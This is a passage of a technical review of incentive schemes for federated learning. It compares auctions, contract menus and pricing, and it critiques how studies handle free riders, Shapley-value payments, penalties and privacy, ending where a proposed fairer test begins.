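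The researchers then trained real models with ten clients for 81 rounds, on CIFAR-10 and images of clothing. They compared the menu with payments that ignored timing, using the same number of clients in each round. With the menu, the model reached the target accuracy in about 20 rounds instead of 61, and its final accuracy was up to 9% higher. The clients with the most data and the greatest variety joined early because the researchers assumed they would respond to the bonus. The experiment therefore supports using good data early, but it doesn't show that a bonus attracts such data. If early rounds have a lasting effect, data from clients that join later may never have much influence on the model.

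### A budget example

A simple example can weigh the value of early rounds against the higher price of hiring many clients at once. It uses the auction prices above and a learning curve assumed purely for illustration, not fitted to any experiment:

accuracy = 90% − 80% · e^(−U/300)

U measures useful work. One client training for one round adds 1 to U, or w if the round is among the first 20. The server has a budget of 523 for 100 rounds and considers two plans:

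- With equal spending, it hires five clients in every round, which gives 500 client-rounds for 523.
- With early-weighted spending, it hires eight clients in each of the first 20 rounds and four in each of the other 80, which gives 480 client-rounds for 516.

| Value of an early round (w) | Accuracy, equal spending | Accuracy, early-weighted spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 79.2% | 80.5% |
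| 3 | 82.2% | 84.4% |

Spending more of the budget in early rounds is better if an early round is worth more than about 1.33 times a later one. The differences are small because each early client costs more under this plan.

With non-IID data, early-weighted spending has another advantage that the formula leaves out. If each client's cost stays the same, equal spending hires the same five clients in all 100 rounds. The early-weighted plan also trains on three other clients' data, though only for 20 rounds.

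### Clients that adjust how much data they contribute

Clients that stay may still change how much they contribute. Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, propose an algorithm called IncentFedAvg, in which each client chooses a new number of training examples, N, after every round. The algorithm uses no money. Clients weigh what they gain from everyone's data against the cost of contributing their own, and follow the rule

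new N = N + s · (benefit of one more example − cost of one more example)

where s is a step size. If the result is outside the client's minimum and maximum, the client uses the nearer limit. The server tells clients how much everyone contributes and weights their models accordingly.

Suppose that for a client contributing N examples, the benefit of one more example minus its cost is 0.05 − N/100,000, so the client would like to contribute 5,000. With a step size of 50,000, a client that starts at 1,000 examples moves to 3,000, then 4,000, then 4,500, halving the gap to 5,000 each time.

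Maleki and colleagues prove that all clients' contributions approach an equilibrium in this way, and that the distance to it shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round. The proof requires the game to be strongly monotone, which roughly means that each client's incentive to add data weakens as it contributes more, and that this effect outweighs the influence of other clients' choices. This condition also ensures that there is only one equilibrium. The model converges at the same time, and halving the permitted error takes at most about four times as many rounds. For neural networks, the error is the squared size of the gradient, so a small error shows that training has levelled off, but not that the model is the best possible.

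The model converges towards the best fit for the data clients choose to contribute, which may be much less than they hold. In one test on handwritten digits, five clients could contribute up to 60,000 examples in total. Three ended up contributing their maximum and two contributed nothing, for a total of 46,000. In another test, each client's gain counted as harm to the others, as it might among competitors. Only two clients stayed, contributing 28,000 examples. The contributions took roughly 1,000 to 1,400 rounds to settle, far longer than many training runs last. The convergence proofs also assume that every client contributes at least one example, so they do not cover clients that leave.

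When there are several equilibria, the algorithm adds a gradually shrinking term meant to steer clients towards the one best for the group. The test with 46,000 examples was supposed to demonstrate this, but benefits and costs per example were constant, so each client did best by contributing its maximum or minimum, whatever the others did. There was therefore only one equilibrium unless a client's benefit exactly equalled its cost. The algorithm also minimizes the added term, which grows with total contributions, so it would favour the smallest total, although the paper states that it favours a large one.

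### Weights that keep clients from leaving

Where IncentFedAvg lets clients withdraw, Yashwanth and colleagues try to keep them by changing how much each one counts in the average. Every round has four steps:

1. The server sends each client the shared model and the weight of that client's last update.
2. The client subtracts its own contribution, trains, and mixes its new model with the remainder at different weights. It measures each mixture's accuracy on data it has set aside and fits a curve to the results.
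3. The client sends the server three numbers that describe the curve, along with the accuracy it requires to stay.
4. The server chooses weights that add up to 1 and make the clients' shortfalls as small as possible, measured by the sum of their squares.

Suppose a client requires 64% accuracy and gets 50 + 100r − 150r² percent at weight r. Such a client needs a weight of at least 0.2. If ten clients had this curve and requirement, the server could satisfy only five.

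To build in a safety margin, the server computes several sets of weights and uses a random mixture of them. It tries to make each client's average accuracy across the sets meet the requirement. Because the curve bends downwards, the client's accuracy at the average weight is higher than this average. In the example, weights of 0.1 and 0.3 give an average accuracy of 62.5%, but a weight of 0.2 gives 64%. With five sets instead of one, participation on CIFAR-10 rose from 29% to 53% and accuracy from 63.8% to 66.9%. The server could have chosen the final weights directly, so the benefit probably comes from the margin rather than the randomness.

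When a client stays out, the server keeps using that client's last update. If no client would stay, the server picks one at random and gives it enough weight to satisfy it. Convergence is guaranteed only down to an error floor, which depends on how far the weights depart from their original targets and how many clients are absent.

The researchers compared the method with ordinary federated averaging in which clients could also refuse the shared model, and with a version in which all clients had to take part for the first five rounds. The table shows accuracy after 100 rounds.

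| Data | Ordinary averaging | Five compulsory rounds first | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.6% | 47.7% | 66.9% |
| Images of clothing | 53.3% | 77.6% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1% | 33.5% | 42.5% |

Participation fell to between 2% and 11% under ordinary averaging. The first shared model, an average of very different local models, was worse than many clients' own, so those clients rejected it. That left fewer updates for the next model, which was even worse. Adjusting the weights used in the average kept participation at 53 to 54%.

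The comparison is biased towards the new method. Its clients decided whether to stay by using their fitted curves, which were slightly optimistic, while other clients judged the actual shared model. When clients judged the actual model under both methods, the new method reached 58% on CIFAR-10 with 40% participation. When all methods used another rule, it reached 48.1%, compared with 47.1% for averaging with five compulsory rounds. On a different split of the data, the figures were 67.0% and 47.7%.

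The method also depends on honest reports. When every client overstated the accuracy it required by 5%, participation on CIFAR-10 fell from 53% to 40%. When they overstated it by 10%, participation fell to 1.3% and the model did no better than guessing. The researchers did not test whether one client could gain by exaggerating while the others were honest, which matters more for predicting what clients would do.

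Five compulsory rounds alone achieved 62 to 81% of the improvement in the table. Yashwanth and colleagues object that compelling clients requires payment or legal authority, but paying for so few rounds might be cheap. At the auction prices above, hiring nine of ten clients for five rounds would cost about 63, compared with 523 for hiring half of them for every round.

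## Checking that paid clients do the work

In the auction for three places, the client with a cost of 5 does best by bidding 5, and the server pays it 6. But the auction gives the client no reason to train.

Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, in *Budget-bounded Incentives for Federated Learning*, divide honest work into two decisions: whether to make the effort to obtain real data and train on it, and whether to send the result unaltered. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe several ways to avoid the effort. A free rider can return the model it received, with or without a small random change to disguise it, or send the difference between the last two shared models. That difference looks like a real update because it is roughly the average of other clients' updates from the previous round. Training usually still converges with free riders present, so the server can't rely on training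 failures to detect them.

False claims about data are harder to catch because the client still sends a real update. They raise the client's payment and distort the model. In federated averaging, a client that trained on 400 examples but claims 800 gets about twice the weight it should have.

### What a client gains by skipping the work

Suppose the server pays the 6 in advance. The client with a cost of 5 makes a profit of 1 if it trains and 6 if it sends an empty or old update. Higher pay does not remove the incentive to skip training, because it raises both profits equally.

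A check with a penalty can remove it. Let d be the probability that the server rejects a fake update, f the probability that it wrongly rejects a real one, and F the penalty for a rejected update. The client's expected profit is

1 − f·F if it trains

6 − d·F if it does not

A client that gains 5 by faking an update does better to train if the penalty F is more than 5/(d − f), where d is the share of fake updates the server detects and f is the share of real updates it wrongly rejects. Without false alarms, F must exceed 10 if the server detects half of all fake updates, and 50 if it detects a tenth. If the check rejects real and fake updates equally often, no penalty is large enough. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, derive the general rule that the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the difference in expected detections.

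The penalty also has an upper limit, because an honest client stays only if f·F is no more than its profit of 1. Both conditions can hold only if the server is at least six times as likely to reject a fake update as a real one. The client with a cost of 2 makes a profit of 4, so for that client the server needs to be only 1.5 times as likely. The high-cost client in the two-type menu makes no profit, so any risk of a false alarm would drive it away unless the server paid it more.

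### Validation, deposits and exclusion

The simplest penalty is to check the update before paying and withhold the payment of 6 if it fails. This is enough if the server detects at least 83% of fake updates and never rejects a real one. If it detects only half, it could also take a deposit of 4 before training and keep it if the update fails. A hospital might agree to this, but few phone owners would. The client also has to trust the server, which profits from every deposit it keeps.

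A client that is excluded for cheating loses its future profits. Suppose the server pays in advance in every round, detects half of all fake updates and permanently excludes any client it catches. If there are no false alarms, the client with a cost of 5 trains until three rounds remain and then starts to cheat, because the profits it could still lose are too small to deter it. The server could prevent this by holding back some earlier pay until the end. A phone that takes part only once has no future profits to lose. Its owner may also be able to return under a new name, which weakens the blacklist that FMore relies on as well.

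Excluding a client after one failed check is too harsh, even when false alarms are rare. If the server wrongly rejects 2% of real updates, it will exclude 87% of honest clients within 100 rounds. It should therefore wait for repeated failures, though this also lets free riders stay longer.

### What secure aggregation and privacy noise hide

All these remedies require the server to judge individual clients, which privacy protections can prevent. Under secure aggregation, clients mask their updates so that the server learns only the total. For example, one client adds a random number that another subtracts, so the two cancel in the sum. Differential privacy may leave each update visible, but the added noise makes real updates harder to tell from random ones.

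| Remedy | What the server must observe | Effect of secure aggregation | Effect of privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment after validation | Each update and its effect on test data | The server can test only the combined update | Small real improvements are hard to see |
| Deposit | Evidence that a particular update failed | The server has no grounds for keeping a deposit | Honest clients lose more deposits |
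| Exclusion | Who failed, and who returns later | The server cannot tell who failed | The server needs more failures to be sure |
| Reputation | Each client's results over many rounds | Only attendance and delays remain visible | A reliable record takes longer to build |
| Payment for measured contribution | The model with and without each update | The server cannot build these models | Payments vary more by chance |

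Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove which program ran, offer a way around this. A client can use one to show that it trained without revealing its update. Huang, Talbi and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning*, consider these environments suited mainly to organisations. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* warns that phones and sensors may be unable to use them. Trusted execution environments also do not show whether the client's data was any good.

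Another compromise is to tell the server only whether a client's score passed a threshold. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) gives everyone who passes an equal share, so a free rider that just reaches the threshold earns as much as a client with an excellent update. The researchers tested this with 30 clients and non-IID handwritten digits. Two clients sent empty updates, two sent random noise and one sent updates that were five rounds old. Late in training, random noise regularly passed, although a version that did not hide the scores still penalized it.

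### Paying for measured influence

Richardson and colleagues propose paying each client in proportion to its influence, which is how much its contribution lowers the model's loss on test data. Clients that submit random or redundant data earn nothing on average. Total payments are proportional to the total fall in loss, so the server can tie its spending to what the improvement is worth.

The influence of one more example is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number already collected. A client paid by influence therefore earns about a hundredth as much for the 1,000th example as for the 100th, although both cost the same to provide. This rewards clients for contributing early, but those who contribute late may not cover their costs.

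Richardson and colleagues prove that if the test data is truthful, a client does best by working honestly or staying out. The proof assumes that clients know nothing about the server's model, but in federated averaging they receive it every round. A free rider that sends the difference between the last two models might lower the loss a little by repeating a useful step, and get paid for it.

The server also needs suitable test data. If the test set contained no scans of a rare disease, a hospital that contributed such scans would earn nothing for them. Clients can supply the test data themselves. Honest work is then an equilibrium, and if true and false data are equally easy to learn, it remains the best choice as long as less than half the test data is false. However, the server must receive each contribution before it can calculate the payment, and Richardson and colleagues leave open how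 to do this privately in the general case.

*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) also attributes free riding to rewards that depend directly on the shared model's accuracy, and adds a scoring function to a Stackelberg game. For checking work, the score matters more than the game, because a posted price alone pays the same for real and fake work. If effort is too expensive, clients still make none.

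### Shapley values

Paying clients by influence can underpay those whose data overlaps. Suppose hospitals A and B hold identical data and C holds different data. A model is worth 30 if trained on data from A, B or both, 18 if trained on C's data alone, and 60 if trained on C's data plus data from A, B or both. Removing only A or only B leaves the value at 60, so influence measured by removing one client at a time gives each of them a payment of zero, even though removing both would cut the value to 18.

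The Shapley value instead averages what a client adds over every order in which the clients could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that excludes client i. |S| is the number of clients in the group, n is the total number of clients, and v is the value of the model a group can train. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which the clients in S, and no others, join before client i.

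| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 42 | 0 | 18 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 42 | 18 |
| Average | 17 | 17 | 26 |

The averages add up to 60, the full value of the model. A client that adds nothing to any group gets zero, and clients that always add the same amount get equal shares.

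These properties do not stop a client from joining under two names. If A registered twice with the same data, C's value would be 27 and the three identical clients would get 11 each. A would collect 22 instead of 17, entirely at B's expense.

### How much Shapley-based payments vary

Training a separate model for every group of clients is rarely practical, so the server often estimates the model each group would have produced by combining that group's updates from one round. It then adds up the resulting values over the rounds. This still takes a lot of computing when there are many clients, and the server has to see every update.

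Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, tested whether these payments depend on how the server combines updates. They used eight aggregation methods, including federated averaging, the median and Krum, which discards updates far from the rest. They did more than 20,000 training runs on four image datasets, with three or five clients.

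Changing the method could shift a client's share by up to 50% of the total reward, and by up to 30% when federated averaging was one of the two methods compared. Typical differences were smaller, but differences this large occurred whether the clients' datasets were similar or very different in size.

Geimer and colleagues also compared the payments with shares based on dataset size. When sizes differed greatly, most methods came closer to these shares than equal payments did. But with federated averaging and two local passes per round, the worst-treated client's share was still off by about 13 percentage points on average on three of the four collections. With Krum, a method that protects the model from attackers, the error reached 51 points on one collection, so such protection can make payments much less accurate. When datasets were almost equal in size, equal payments came closer than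 any of the eight methods.

Dataset size was a reasonable standard here because every client had a similar mix of images. The experiment therefore does not show how well Shapley values reward rare data, an important reason for using them.

Such variation is a serious risk for hospitals that have to cover their costs. Suppose three hospitals share €90,000, and each expects €30,000 and has costs of €20,000. If one hospital's share fell by 15 percentage points, it would receive €13,500 less and lose €3,500. The server should at least fix the aggregation method and the formula before anyone joins, and test both in trial runs. It could also guarantee each hospital its costs and use Shapley values only to divide the rest, but then the guaranteed part would need its own check against free riding.

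Shapley values may be more useful for finding bad updates than for setting exact payments. Huang, Talbi and colleagues trained a model with four clients, up to three of which mislabelled 10% to 100% of their images. They compared Shapley values with influence and a reputation score that counted how often a client improved the model. All three measures gave honest clients higher scores on average, and Shapley values best separated honest clients from those that mislabelled images. Each client had a random sample of the same set of images, so the test included no honest clients with unusual data.

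### Charging clients to download the model

In asynchronous training, the server updates the model whenever results arrive instead of waiting for every client. A client can then keep downloading the latest model without contributing. Pan, Lu and colleagues, in *OPTION*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, charge a fee for each download and pay a reward for each upload. The prices have to meet three conditions:

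- The download fee must be at least as high as the cost of updating the client's old version. The server estimates this cost from the improvement in test accuracy.
- A client that takes part must not lose by it.
- Total rewards minus total fees must stay within the budget.

The fee works like a deposit. If the fee is 4, the reward is 10 and training costs 5, a client that does the work makes a profit of 1. A client that downloads the model and leaves without training has paid 4 for it. The server recalculates prices every round and gives more weight to conditions it has recently failed to meet.

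The server chooses who receives the model with a probability proportional to e^(−version gap − cost). A client whose cost is 5 units higher is about 148 times less likely to receive it, which could exclude clients with poor connections. The paper says the rule favours clients with older versions, but if the version gap is a positive number, the formula favours clients with newer versions.

Pan and colleagues simulated 80 clients with a total budget of 40,000. They compared OPTION with three other methods. FRAD detects free riders from their contributions and reputation, ANALYTICS balances payments against accuracy, and OIMAF is an incentive scheme for asynchronous training. The table shows the shared model's accuracy, then the average accuracy of the clients' versions.

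| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTION | 93.8% / 93.4% | 85.3% / 81.7% | 41.0% / 32.9% |
| OIMAF | 92.4% / 89.9% | 81.1% / 73.3% | 36.9% / 29.3% |
| ANALYTICS | 91.9% / 90.7% | 72.2% / 69.3% | 31.6% / 27.5% |
| FRAD | 90.9% / 87.6% | 78.4% / 68.7% | 24.5% / 23.9% |

The reported gains are at least 23.97% more valid updates and at least 3.01% higher accuracy. The 3.01% is a relative gain in the average accuracy of the clients' versions of the model on the digits dataset, equal to 2.7 percentage points. The shared model's lead was only 1.3 points on digits, but about 4 points on the other two datasets.

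The gain in updates was measured by counting clients that failed to upload, with each client's probability of failure set by a formula. The results suggest that the prices keep more clients contributing, but they do not show that the scheme catches fake updates. The scheme rewards "verified contributions", so the server still needs a way to verify them.

### Charging for distorted updates

A client that does train may still gain by exaggerating its updates. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients and a model that is a single number. The best value is 0 for the first client and 2 for the third. With honest updates, the model settles at 1.25, but if the first client triples its updates, it settles at about 0.94. This lowers the first client's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third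 client's from 3.69 to 5.39.

Their remedy is to charge client i in every round

C · (‖mᵢ‖² − average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other clients)

where mᵢ is the update it sends, ‖mᵢ‖² is the sum of the squares of the update's entries, and C sets the size of the payments. Suppose three clients each send an update with a squared size of 4. Nobody pays. If one of them doubles its update, the squared size becomes 16, so it pays 12C and the other two receive 6C each. The charges always add up to zero, so the server has no financial reason to manipulate them.

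Chakarov and colleagues prove that, for bowl-shaped losses, a client can gain very little under the rule by exaggerating its updates when the others are honest. They tested the rule on handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare's plays, with one of three clients multiplying its updates by up to 3. Without charges, exaggerating clearly helped the client on handwriting and Shakespeare, but only slightly on tweets. With high enough charges, the client did better by sending honest updates. The rule also worked with federated averaging.

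However, the rule rewards free riders. In the example, a client that sent an empty update would receive 4C. The proof assumes that clients only enlarge their updates or add noise, so the server needs a separate check for missing work. An honest client with unusual data may also have to pay. If its updates have a squared size of 9 and the other clients' updates have 4, it pays 5C every round. Noise added for privacy also raises the charge. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot measure the sizes.

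### Clients that train for the test

Clients may try to raise any score that is measured instead of improving the model. Kim and colleagues trained a model on images of clothing with 30 clients. In one version of the experiment, 30% of the clients ignored five of the ten kinds of clothing and trained to do well on a public test that covered only the other five.

| Accuracy | All clients honest | 30% train for the test |
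|---|---|---|
| Public test | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| All ten kinds | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| The five ignored kinds | 89.8% | 86.2% |

A server that paid according to the public test would have rewarded these clients, and it could not have detected the problem even from overall accuracy. In another experiment, weighting the ignored kinds at 60% of the public score reduced the damage to them from 5.2 percentage points to 2.9. Hidden tests can also help if clients cannot work out what the tests contain.

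Kim and colleagues also tested privacy noise. The damage was 5.4 points without noise, 5.1 with a little and 6.3 with more. They suggest that noise makes cheating harder to control, but the experiment included no checks or penalties, so it is weak evidence for this.

In a separate simulation without real training, cheating clients destroyed 66.8% of the benefit of working together. Raising the penalty fivefold reduced this loss only to 64.3%, while participation hardly changed. Even the highest penalty was apparently too low to stop most of the cheating.

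### When penalties drive out honest clients

Checks that look for unusual updates are more likely to reject honest clients with unusual data. Suppose the client again has a cost of 5 and a payment of 6, and the server detects half of all fake updates. It wrongly rejects 2% of real updates from clients with common data, but 20% from those with unusual data. The table shows expected profits.

| Penalty | Common data, trains | Unusual data, trains | Either client, skips training |
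|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.88 | −0.20 | 3.00 |
| 11 | 0.78 | −1.20 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.70 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

With a penalty of 6, both clients cheat. At 11, the client with common data trains, but the one with unusual data still does best by cheating. At 15, the client with unusual data leaves. To keep that client and have it train, the server would have to set the penalty to at least 16.67 and pay the client at least 8.33.

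Kim and colleagues describe a similar range, with a lower limit that stops cheating and an upper limit beyond which useful cooperation ends. They state that the lower limit never exceeds the upper one, but their proof does not rule out an empty range. In this example, the client with unusual data tolerates a penalty of at most 5 at the original payment, which is too low to stop anyone cheating.

Reputation can reduce false alarms by combining evidence from many rounds. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) calculates a reliability score from two checks. The first compares the time a client takes with the time its declared hardware should need. The second looks for unusual contributions, as a sign that the client added more privacy noise than the server allows. Payments depend on this score, the client's speed and how closely its update agrees with those of other clients.

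A free rider could pass the speed check by waiting before it sends its update. The check for unusual contributions can also flag rare data as excessive noise. MURIM gives rare kinds of update more weight in the model, but this doesn't help clients it has already removed.

Ten of the 100 clients were dishonest. With IID data, MURIM removed all ten and no honest clients. With non-IID data, it had to remove honest clients to catch the last dishonest ones. The table shows averages for the task of predicting people's income.

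| Required reliability | Honest clients removed, of 90 | Dishonest clients left, of 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 | 56.3% |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 49.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 | 46.9% |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 0 | 63.1% |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 | 58.9% |

Accuracy did not fall steadily as the server removed more honest clients. With IID data, accuracy varied from 67.7% to 74.9% even though the server removed the same number of clients at every threshold, so differences of several points may have nothing to do with which clients were removed. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that honesty is a client's best choice or that the scheme withstands collusion.

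Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this harm. If a server removes the only clinic with scans of a rare disease, the model may fail on that disease while its average accuracy hardly changes or even rises. The server should measure accuracy separately for each kind of data, using test examples it keeps after the clients that hold such data have left.

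## Testing whether payment improves the model

A payment improves the model only if it changes which clients take part or how much work they do, and that change makes the model more accurate. Most experiments test only the second condition. Researchers calculate how clients would respond to a payment, then train a model with the clients predicted to join.

Most experiments also test only one of the three approaches. Luo and colleagues compared their prices with other prices, Ding and colleagues compared their contracts with a uniform contract, and Zeng and colleagues compared FMore with random selection. Cao and colleagues compared their Stackelberg game with fixed and random prices, measuring payoffs and the amount of data supplied. Such tests can show that one price is better than another, but they don't show whether a server should use pricing, an auction or contracts.

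### Server profit under a contract and a Stackelberg game

*Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* contains the best-known comparison across approaches. The researchers simulated 100 clients, each with a random sample of handwritten digits. The clients were divided into ten equally common types by the quality of their data, with accuracy between 20% and 92%. Each item on the menu specified a processor speed and a reward. Clients with better data needed fewer local passes, so they used less energy at a given speed.

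The server earned a higher profit with the menu than in a Stackelberg game. The researchers argue that a server offering only a few items can keep more of the gain, while clients in a Stackelberg game choose whatever is best for themselves. But clients also do that with a menu. A better explanation, as in the numerical example, is that a price per unit overpays for the first, cheap units of work.

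One result suggests the comparison was uneven. The researchers report a higher profit for the menu than for their Stackelberg games in general, including one in which the server knew each client's type and left clients with no profit. No scheme can earn the server more than that game does under the same conditions, so the models must have differed in other ways besides what the server knew. The researchers took the Stackelberg game from a paper on devices that harvest energy from wireless signals.

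The comparison also says nothing about the accuracy of the trained model. The server's profit from one client is

ω · ln(T_max − T) − l · R

where T is the time the client needs for a round, T_max is the longest time the server will tolerate, R is the reward, and ω and l are weights. The formula takes the model's target accuracy as fixed and values only speed. The abstract mentions improved learning accuracy, but the results consist of the server's profit and the clients' payoffs. In one graph, profit falls as the researchers lower the best data accuracy from 98% to 78%, but this is the accuracy of the clients' data, not of the model.

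The survey *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* repeats the profit result, so it is not separate evidence. Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison and also measured payoffs. In their simulation, the server's profit fell as the number of client types increased, whereas it rose in the 2019 simulation.

### Accuracy under contract pay and equal pay

*A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, from 2021, measures accuracy. Clients pay a fee to register and receive a reward if their model passes the server's test. A client's chance of passing is θ·e, where θ is the quality of its data and e is its effort, between 0 and 1. Effort costs the client ce²/2, so its best choice is e = θR/c, where R is the reward.

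The researchers trained models on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and compared three schemes:

- Contract pay, with each client's weight in the average proportional to its reward.
- Contract pay, with equal weights.
- Equal pay, with equal weights.

For a fair comparison, every client under equal pay had the contract's average reward and average effort. The scheme with contract pay and reward-based weights produced the most accurate model on both datasets. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give exact values, and they cover a single round of training.

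A strength of this design is that it changes the payment and the weights separately. The effect of the payment, however, depends on the effort formula, because the researchers calculated effort and did not observe anyone working harder for more money. In the digits test, the contract gave the client with the least data (1,000 examples) an effort of 0.28 and the client with the most (16,000 examples) an effort of 0.94. Equal pay gave both an effort of about 0.58. Averaged over examples instead of clients, effort under the contract was 0.74, about 28% higher than under equal pay for the same total reward.

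The benefit of reward-based weights may not need a contract either. Federated averaging usually weights clients by data size, which would give the largest client in the digits test 27% of the total weight and the smallest 2%. The reward-based weights are about 16% and 5%. Comparing them with equal weights therefore uses a weaker baseline than the usual algorithm.

The paper's solution also pays every type the full value of its model to the server, but only the best type should get that undistorted offer, as in the two-type menu. With the paper's figures, the server would do better to pay the lowest type about 10% less. That type would then put in less effort, but the server would also pay less information rent to the others.

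A model that was 93% accurate on a client's own data was only 46% accurate on the server's test data, because the client's data did not cover the same range. The researchers therefore set low pass marks, from 23% for the lowest type to 41% for the highest. If the pass marks were higher, honest clients with unusual data could fail the test and lose their fee.

### Welfare and model quality in SWAN

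Li and colleagues tested a scheme called SWAN on 20 Raspberry Pis with a desktop computer as the server. A client can train the model, buy it or do without. The server uses buyers' money to reward the clients that train. It sets the price and rewards so that every client gets the same payoff whether it trains or buys, and this payoff rises with the total gain. Setting them requires information about the costs of each type of client.

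The main results compare SWAN with the best that ordinary federated learning could achieve when only clients that train get the model. Welfare is the total value of the model to clients minus the cost of training. Incentive costs are what the server has to add from its own funds.

| Test | Change in welfare | Change in incentive costs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, at different training costs | +352% | −93% |
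| Digits, at different error limits | +100% | −79% |
| CIFAR-10, at different training costs | +90% | −68% |
| CIFAR-10, at different error limits | +110% | −100% |

Much of the gain in welfare may come from letting more clients have the model. Suppose five of 20 clients train at a cost of 4 each, and the model is worth 10 to every client. If only those five get it, welfare is 5 × (10 − 4) = 30. If the other 15 can buy the same model, welfare is 20 × 10 − 5 × 4 = 180, six times as high.

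In Li and colleagues' scheme, SWAN, the server sets a maximum loss on test data, and the scheme maximizes welfare within that limit. On digit data, a simpler scheme with fixed rewards worked only when the permitted loss was at least 1.332, while SWAN could meet stricter limits. This is evidence that better rewards can make a better model possible, but the paper's headline percentages do not measure accuracy.

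They also depend on how much clients value a lower loss. The researchers set the model's value to a client at 40 divided by the 16th power of the loss. Reducing the loss by 1.3%, from 1.35 to 1.332, therefore makes the model 24% more valuable. A hospital might not notice such a small reduction in loss.

The experiments also show that attracting more clients can make a model worse, even with IID data. When clients with 50 digits each joined five clients with 300 each, the loss rose until four of the smaller clients had joined, then began to fall. The researchers' error formula has the same pattern because it gives every client equal weight, so a small, noisy dataset counts as much as a large one. Under the same assumptions, weighting clients by their number of examples would remove the problem without changing payments.

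### An auction and a price on the same clients

The recent test that comes closest to comparing the approaches is the privacy experiment by Sun and colleagues. It tested auctions and MFG-Pricing, which prices data from large numbers of clients without an auction. Each method had the same 100 simulated clients and a budget of 50 per round. In the table, PAC is the auction that closely resembles Singer's rule, and RegretNet is an earlier auction run by a neural network.

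| Method | Paid per round | Digits, mildly non-IID | Digits, strongly non-IID | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFG-Pricing | 50.0 | 91.9% | 84.8% | 36.1% |
| PAC | 8.2 | 92.6% | 84.9% | 36.8% |
| VCG | 8.2 | 92.6% | 85.5% | 36.4% |
| RegretNet | 49.2 | 92.8% | 86.3% | 36.6% |

The pricing method's accuracy was never more than 1.5 percentage points below that of any of these auctions. Each figure is an average of five runs, and accuracy typically varied between runs by 0.7 to 2.3 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. But spending differed widely. Sun and colleagues report that the server bought nearly the same average amount of privacy under every method, yet paid six times as much for it under MFG-Pricing as under VCG.

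RegretNet is also an auction and cost nearly as much as MFG-Pricing, so auctions are not necessarily cheaper than pricing. Sun and colleagues did not train the learned auctions to save money, and they did not test a contract menu.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the accuracy of models trained under two of the three approaches with the same clients, costs and total spending. Some recent papers choose an approach on theoretical grounds. In *Incentive-Aware Resource Allocation Using Double Auction for Many-to-Many Federated Learning*, Wang and Yen prefer auctions because auctions can handle many parties with private information, and they cite the survey by Tu and colleagues in support. In their scheme, several servers and many clients submit bids. They assume IID data and predict accuracy from a curve that rises with the total amount of data, so they do not test what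 happens when the cheapest clients hold unrepresentative data.

A payment rule can also change who gets the money without affecting the model. *FedMark-FM* (Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) studies a market in which clients help adapt a large general-purpose model to new tasks. It replaces the usual way of crediting contributions with one that follows the order in which the system uses them. The two rankings of contributors had a correlation of 0.76, and the groups selected under the two rules overlapped by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new rule may be fairer, but it did not change performance on held-out tasks.

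### Why the experiments are hard to compare

Researchers usually invent the clients' costs, and the costs they choose can determine which scheme performs best. In the numerical example, the menu outperformed the simple price when the server's cost estimates were correct, but did worse when all costs were 10% higher than estimated. An experiment that gives the server the true distribution of costs therefore favours the menu.

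Costs in these simulations are also often unrelated to the kind of data a client holds. In reality, a hospital with scans of a rare disease may have higher legal costs than one with common scans. If so, selecting the cheapest clients harms the model more than it does in a simulation with randomly assigned costs.

Most of the models learn to recognise small images. Handwritten digits are so easy to recognise that a few clients with varied data can produce an accurate model, which hides differences between payment schemes. Researchers create the clients by dividing up a public image collection, so nobody in the experiment has data they would hesitate to share.

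The simulated clients calculate their best response exactly. Real clients may ignore a small payment, misunderstand a menu or refuse at any price, as some participants did in the laboratory experiments by Benndorf and Normann. A model in which clients join whenever the payment exceeds a modest cost leaves such people out.

Many baselines also differ from the new scheme in more than one way. FMore, for example, differs from random selection in both its selection rule and its payments, so the selection rule alone may explain any improvement in the model.

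*Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint* (2022) has a more informative design. The researchers deliberately mislabelled some clients' images. Of the 30 clients, 15 had only correct labels, and three groups of five had 70%, 40% and 10% correct labels. With a budget of 80 per task, they compared their auction with random hiring and with a rule based on bids alone. They reported both the share of hired clients with correct labels and the model's loss. The loss was much lower with the auction than with either baseline, and the hiring figures help explain why. The data was otherwise IID, so the test does not show whether the auction would keep clients with rare data.

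### A fairer test

The following procedure separates the effect of selecting different clients from the effect of paying them differently:

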